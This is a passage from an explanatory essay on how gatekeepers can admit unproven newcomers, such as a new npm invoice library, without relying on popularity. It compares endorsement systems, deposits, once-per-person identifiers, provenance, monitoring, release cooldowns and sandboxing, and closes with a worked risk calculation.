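Each *R* is an endorser's reputation, each *E* is the share of that endorser's support that goes to the newcomer, and α is the weight the system gives to ratings instead of endorsements. Suppose α is 0.5 and a maintainer with a reputation of 80 endorses four new projects equally. Each project starts with 10 points, before the system rescales everyone's scores. If the maintainer endorsed 40 projects, each would start with one point, so an endorser can't give out unlimited trust.

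When a member gets bad ratings, RepuLink also lowers the reputation of those who endorsed that member and, by a smaller amount, of those who endorsed the endorsers. Good ratings reward endorsers in the same way. Wu and Konstantinidis simulated two members who each behaved well 60% of the time. The one who had endorsed a reliable member ended with a score of about 0.87, and the one who had endorsed a bad member with about 0.60.

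There is little evidence that this helps with the cold start. In one test, a newcomer with 50 mostly well-regarded endorsers started with a high score, but the formula guarantees that. The ratings came from two Bitcoin marketplaces that had no endorsements, so the researchers used trust links from Epinions, a consumer review site, instead. RepuLink ranked members most accurately when α was 0.9, the highest value tested. At that setting, the maintainer's four projects would start with two points each instead of 10. A project without an endorser starts with zero at any setting.

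Ghostty, an open-source terminal program, already uses a simpler system to deal with poor code changes made with AI. *Vouch*, by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto (mitchellh), explains that somebody must vouch for a person before they can take part in certain ways, such as submitting code. The project keeps the names in a text file, which can also list people it has denounced. Other projects can import the file, so a contributor trusted by one project doesn't have to start from nothing in the next.

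The *Vouch* documentation describes no penalty for vouching for someone who proves untrustworthy, so a careless sponsor loses nothing, and the mistake can spread to other projects that import the list. A project can also choose to admit strangers and block only people it has denounced. This is much easier on newcomers, but a denounced user can return under a new account.

Vouch covers contributors, but a gatekeeper could use the same kind of list for package authors. It would have to choose carefully whose vouches count. rosslazer's *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* describes a score that combines many projects' lists and gives more weight to vouches from projects with more stars. Under that score, an author wouldn't need a popular project but would need vouches from people who run one.

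### Who has nobody to ask?

The author of the invoice library, who works alone, might not find a sponsor, although the XZ Utils attacker, who spent years winning a maintainer's trust, probably could have.

Social ties seem to provide some of the same information as ratings. Holtz, Dow and Aral, in *Can Social Networks Substitute for Reputation Systems*, studied a marketplace inside a large social network, where buyers could see things like mutual friends. The company introduced ratings early in 25 randomly chosen American states and later in 24 others. Ratings had no detectable effect on how many people visited, posted items or started conversations. The estimated effect on conversations was a 0.9% fall, with a plausible range from a 2.8% fall to a 1.1% rise.

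The result is weaker than it looks because 19 of the 25 early states had ratings for only four weeks before the other states got them, and people left ratings less than 3% of the time. The experiment also didn't remove the social information, so it can't show how much trust it created. A separate company experiment found that buyers were more likely to contact a seller when they saw the seller's social information.

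Holtz and colleagues warn that relying on social ties may disadvantage people with few connections, and that formal reputation systems probably still matter where people can easily create pseudonymous accounts. Package registries allow this. Endorsements should therefore be one way to pass a gate, and people who have no contacts should have another.

### Putting money at risk

Friedman and Resnick considered charging a fee for each new identity, which would discourage cheats from starting again without anyone having to mistreat newcomers. But people value money differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a player gains about 10 in total from cooperating, and a given fee matters only a hundredth as much to a wealthy player as to a poor one. With the same gain from cheating and the same 90% chance of staying as in the earlier example of dues, the fee must be about 111 to deter a wealthy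 cheat, but a poor player won't pay more than 10 to join.

A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest people. If a registry holds $500 for a year and the author could have earned 5% interest on it, the deposit costs an honest author $25 and a cheat $500. But an unpaid maintainer may not have $500 to spare, and an attacker who expects to steal a company's passwords will hardly notice the loss. Someone also has to decide who forfeits a deposit. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees because they don't need a central authority to judge anyone's behavior.

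In the early 2000s, the company IronPort ran a scheme like this for email, called Bonded Sender. Businesses posted a bond, participating providers let their mail past some filters, and the businesses lost part of the bond if they drew too many complaints. The bond gave senders a reason to behave, however new they were. It suited companies with large mailings better than a local news site with 200 subscribers, which would have to tie up money for a very small amount of mail. A rival could also subscribe and file false complaints.

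### An identity that nobody can replace

In Friedman and Resnick's other proposal, which doesn't depend on wealth, a trusted intermediary gives each person one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each community. People can still take part under ordinary pseudonyms, but others have good reason to distrust anyone who does. Cheats can't get a second identifier and return as newcomers, so honest newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment until they build a reputation.

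The identifier doesn't have to reveal who the person is. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to a sealed envelope that contains a new pseudonym and a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks the applicant's real signature on the outside, confirms that the applicant has never applied before, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the pseudonym inside. In practice, encryption replaces the envelope. Applicants should wait before using the pseudonym, or the intermediary could guess whose it is from the timing.

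This would suit the developer of an app for dissidents better than Android's identity check, though the developer would still have to show the intermediary some proof of identity. A criminal could pay other people to apply. The identifier weakens the case for dues, but it can't prevent a first offense, so inspection would still be needed.

### Certifying a publisher

A news publisher can offer evidence about how it operates. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organization, leads the Journalism Trust Initiative, whose standard covers topics such as ownership, sources of income and corrections. An outlet answers questions about its procedures, publishes the answers and can then have an independent auditor check them.

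A new local news site can write a corrections policy before it has any readers, so certification that checks for one is a much fairer test than a count of links. But the paperwork and the audit take up a larger share of a two-person newsroom's time than of a national newspaper's. Certification also can't establish that any particular article is accurate. To find out whether it helps newcomers, researchers could run an experiment like Schuster and colleagues' and give certificates to some of the invented sources.

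### Showing where a package came from

Provenance is checkable evidence of who built a piece of software and from which source code. When an automated system builds a package, it can attach a signed record naming the repository and the build instructions. If the invoice library's developer sets this up, a gatekeeper can check that the package on npm came from the public code, even if the library has no users yet.

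Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51.4% of a sample of popular npm packages but only 25.9% of a random sample, all of them packages with regular releases. A gate that required provenance today would therefore favor established projects, though an author who publishes from a supported build system could add provenance much sooner than they could earn stars.

A criminal can also publish malware with accurate provenance. pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, has an optional rule that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than an earlier release's. Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on 41 malicious releases from attacks with stolen credentials. The rule caught 17, but the attackers could have avoided detection on 15 of those by adding their own evidence of origin.

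The rule also prevented people from installing the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages. In 14 cases the cause was a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The rule compares a release with earlier ones, so it can't help judge a newcomer's first release.

### Watching the work instead of the worker

A gatekeeper can judge a first release by inspecting it, and the best scanner in Guo and colleagues' comparison did this well. The gatekeeper can also monitor a newcomer after letting it in, for example by recording which files a software package opens and which sites it contacts.

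The best evidence on how monitoring affects newcomers comes from freelance work. *Monitoring and the Cold Start Problem in Digital Platforms* (Liang, Hong and Gu) studied a large online labor platform that let employers oversee work as it happened. After monitoring began, projects received 27.8% more bids, mainly from inexperienced workers. Employers' preference for experienced workers weakened, and neither completed projects nor review ratings fell significantly.

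Labor costs also fell by 19.5% on average, which is good for employers but may mean lower pay for workers, who gave up some privacy too. With a package, the privacy risk falls on its users, if the monitoring records their invoices. An employer who sees a freelancer doing nothing can stop paying, but by the time a monitor records a stolen password leaving the machine, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

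### Lessons from Wikipedia's newcomers

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, and other volunteers can then undo the edit. The number of active editors on its English edition kept falling after 2007. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) found that the quality of newcomers had stayed roughly the same, but volunteers using semi-automated tools were rejecting more of their early edits. Well-meaning newcomers whose early edits were rejected were less likely to stay.

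Judging the contribution therefore doesn't guarantee that good newcomers will stay. A first edit can have a real fault, such as a missing source, that its author would gladly fix if somebody explained it. A scanner that rejects the invoice library should likewise show the author which file caused the problem and how to request a human review.

Reviewers who judge the author can also miss bad work by people who look respectable. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied software that estimates how likely a Wikipedia edit is to be damaging and flags those above a threshold. Edits just above and just below the threshold are almost equally suspicious, so comparing them isolates the effect of the flag. Volunteers undid flagged edits more often, especially those by established editors. Without a flag, volunteers had relied more on signs such as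 whether the editor had an account or a profile page, and had missed bad edits by editors who had them.

The software also used some information about the editor, so this didn't test judging by content alone. But the result suggests that evidence about the work can make gatekeepers stricter with incumbents as well as fairer to newcomers. The flags also made other volunteers less likely to reverse the decision later.

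### Giving unknown code less access

Many packages can run a script as soon as somebody installs them. GitHub, which owns npm, explains that attackers use these scripts to steal passwords and keys without waiting for a program to use the package. Some popular packages legitimately need the scripts. Since version 12, npm has blocked install scripts unless the user allows them, as GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

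GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes how a programmer lists the blocked packages, approves the ones they trust and saves the choices with the project. The rule is the same for every package, but users will probably approve a famous one more readily than an unknown one. The invoice library's author can avoid this disadvantage by making the library work without a script. npm 12 also blocks packages that come straight from a Git repository or a web address, which adds a step for newcomers who haven't published in the registry.

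Malware can still act when the program runs. A stronger restriction is to run the invoice library in an isolated environment where it can read only one folder of invoices and can't use the internet. That wouldn't work for a library that sends invoices to an online service.

### How long should anyone wait for a release?

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes an installer or update tool ignore new releases for a few days. Santos-Grueiro calculated that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases published with stolen credentials, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40.

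daniakash.pages.dev's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* examined a wider range of attacks and found waiting less effective. A seven-day wait would probably have blocked 11 incidents and shortened people's exposure to two more. It would have done little against sabotage by maintainers or long infiltrations such as the SolarWinds attack, which lasted about nine months. Attacks with stolen credentials are the kind that waiting handles best, because the real maintainer often notices quickly.

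Waiting before adopting a new release is becoming normal. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them had tried a cooldown, most commonly of seven days. Dependabot now waits three days by default, except for security updates, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that Renovate, a similar tool, recommends the same wait for npm packages.

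A cooldown restricts new projects more than established ones. A user who has to wait seven days for an established project's latest release can install the previous one in the meantime. A new library has no previous release, so nobody with a strict seven-day cooldown can install it in its first week. pnpm's default one-day wait avoids this by allowing a release less than a day old when no older one is suitable.

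### Does somebody have to go first?

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait rely on others to install the malware and get hurt. If everyone waited a week, the attack might go unnoticed for a week longer.

*Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a reply from William Woodruff, who had recommended cooldowns. Woodruff points out that security companies have a financial reason to find malware quickly and can examine a release without using it in a real project. This answers the objection for malware that scanners can recognize, but if only victims can discover an attack, someone still has to use the release first.

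Paterson would have the registry hold every release for a few days before distributing it. Scanners and volunteers could examine it during that time, and the registry could notify the maintainers, who would see at once if somebody had published without their permission. Everyone would get the protection, including people who had never heard of cooldowns.

Security fixes would need a faster route, but a malicious maintainer could use that route too, as a reader commented under Brockmeier's article. Paterson also suggests selling faster reviews to companies. This would help pay for the system, but it would let incumbents with money release sooner than volunteers.

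### Admitting the invoice library

A gatekeeper could combine several of these measures without considering how many stars a project has. The invoice library's author would get a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, set up provenance and make sure the library needs no install script. The registry would scan the release and hold it for three days. The user's agent would then run it without internet access, in a folder that contains only invoices.

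In this invented example, the library is one of 10,000 new packages, of which 1.5% are malicious. As in the earlier calculation, the scanner passes 9,704 good packages and nine malicious ones. Researchers find six of those nine during the wait. The harm from a malicious package would be 5,000 times the benefit of a good one, but the restrictions prevent 90% of that harm.

| Measures in place | Risk that the library is malicious | Highest risk worth accepting | Decision |
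|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 0.02% | Refuse |
| Scan | 0.09% | 0.02% | Refuse |
| Scan and wait | 0.03% | 0.02% | Refuse |
| Scan, wait and restrictions | 0.03% | 0.2% | Admit |

The restrictions are decisive because they raise the level of risk the gatekeeper can accept. The scan is still necessary, because waiting and restrictions alone would leave a risk of about 0.5% if researchers again found two-thirds of the malware. Provenance isn't part of this calculation, but it lets the gatekeeper check that the package came from the public code. The identifier makes it harder for the author to return under a new name after a malicious update.

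If attackers disguised their code well enough to cut the scanner's detection rate to 24%, the risk after all three measures would be about 0.4%, and the gatekeeper would have to refuse the library. An endorsement could then help. If 40% of honest authors can find a sponsor but only 5% of malicious ones can, the risk among endorsed packages falls to about 0.05%, and the gatekeeper can admit them. The other 60% of honest authors would still be outside, so the gatekeeper could offer a review by a person to anyone without a sponsor.
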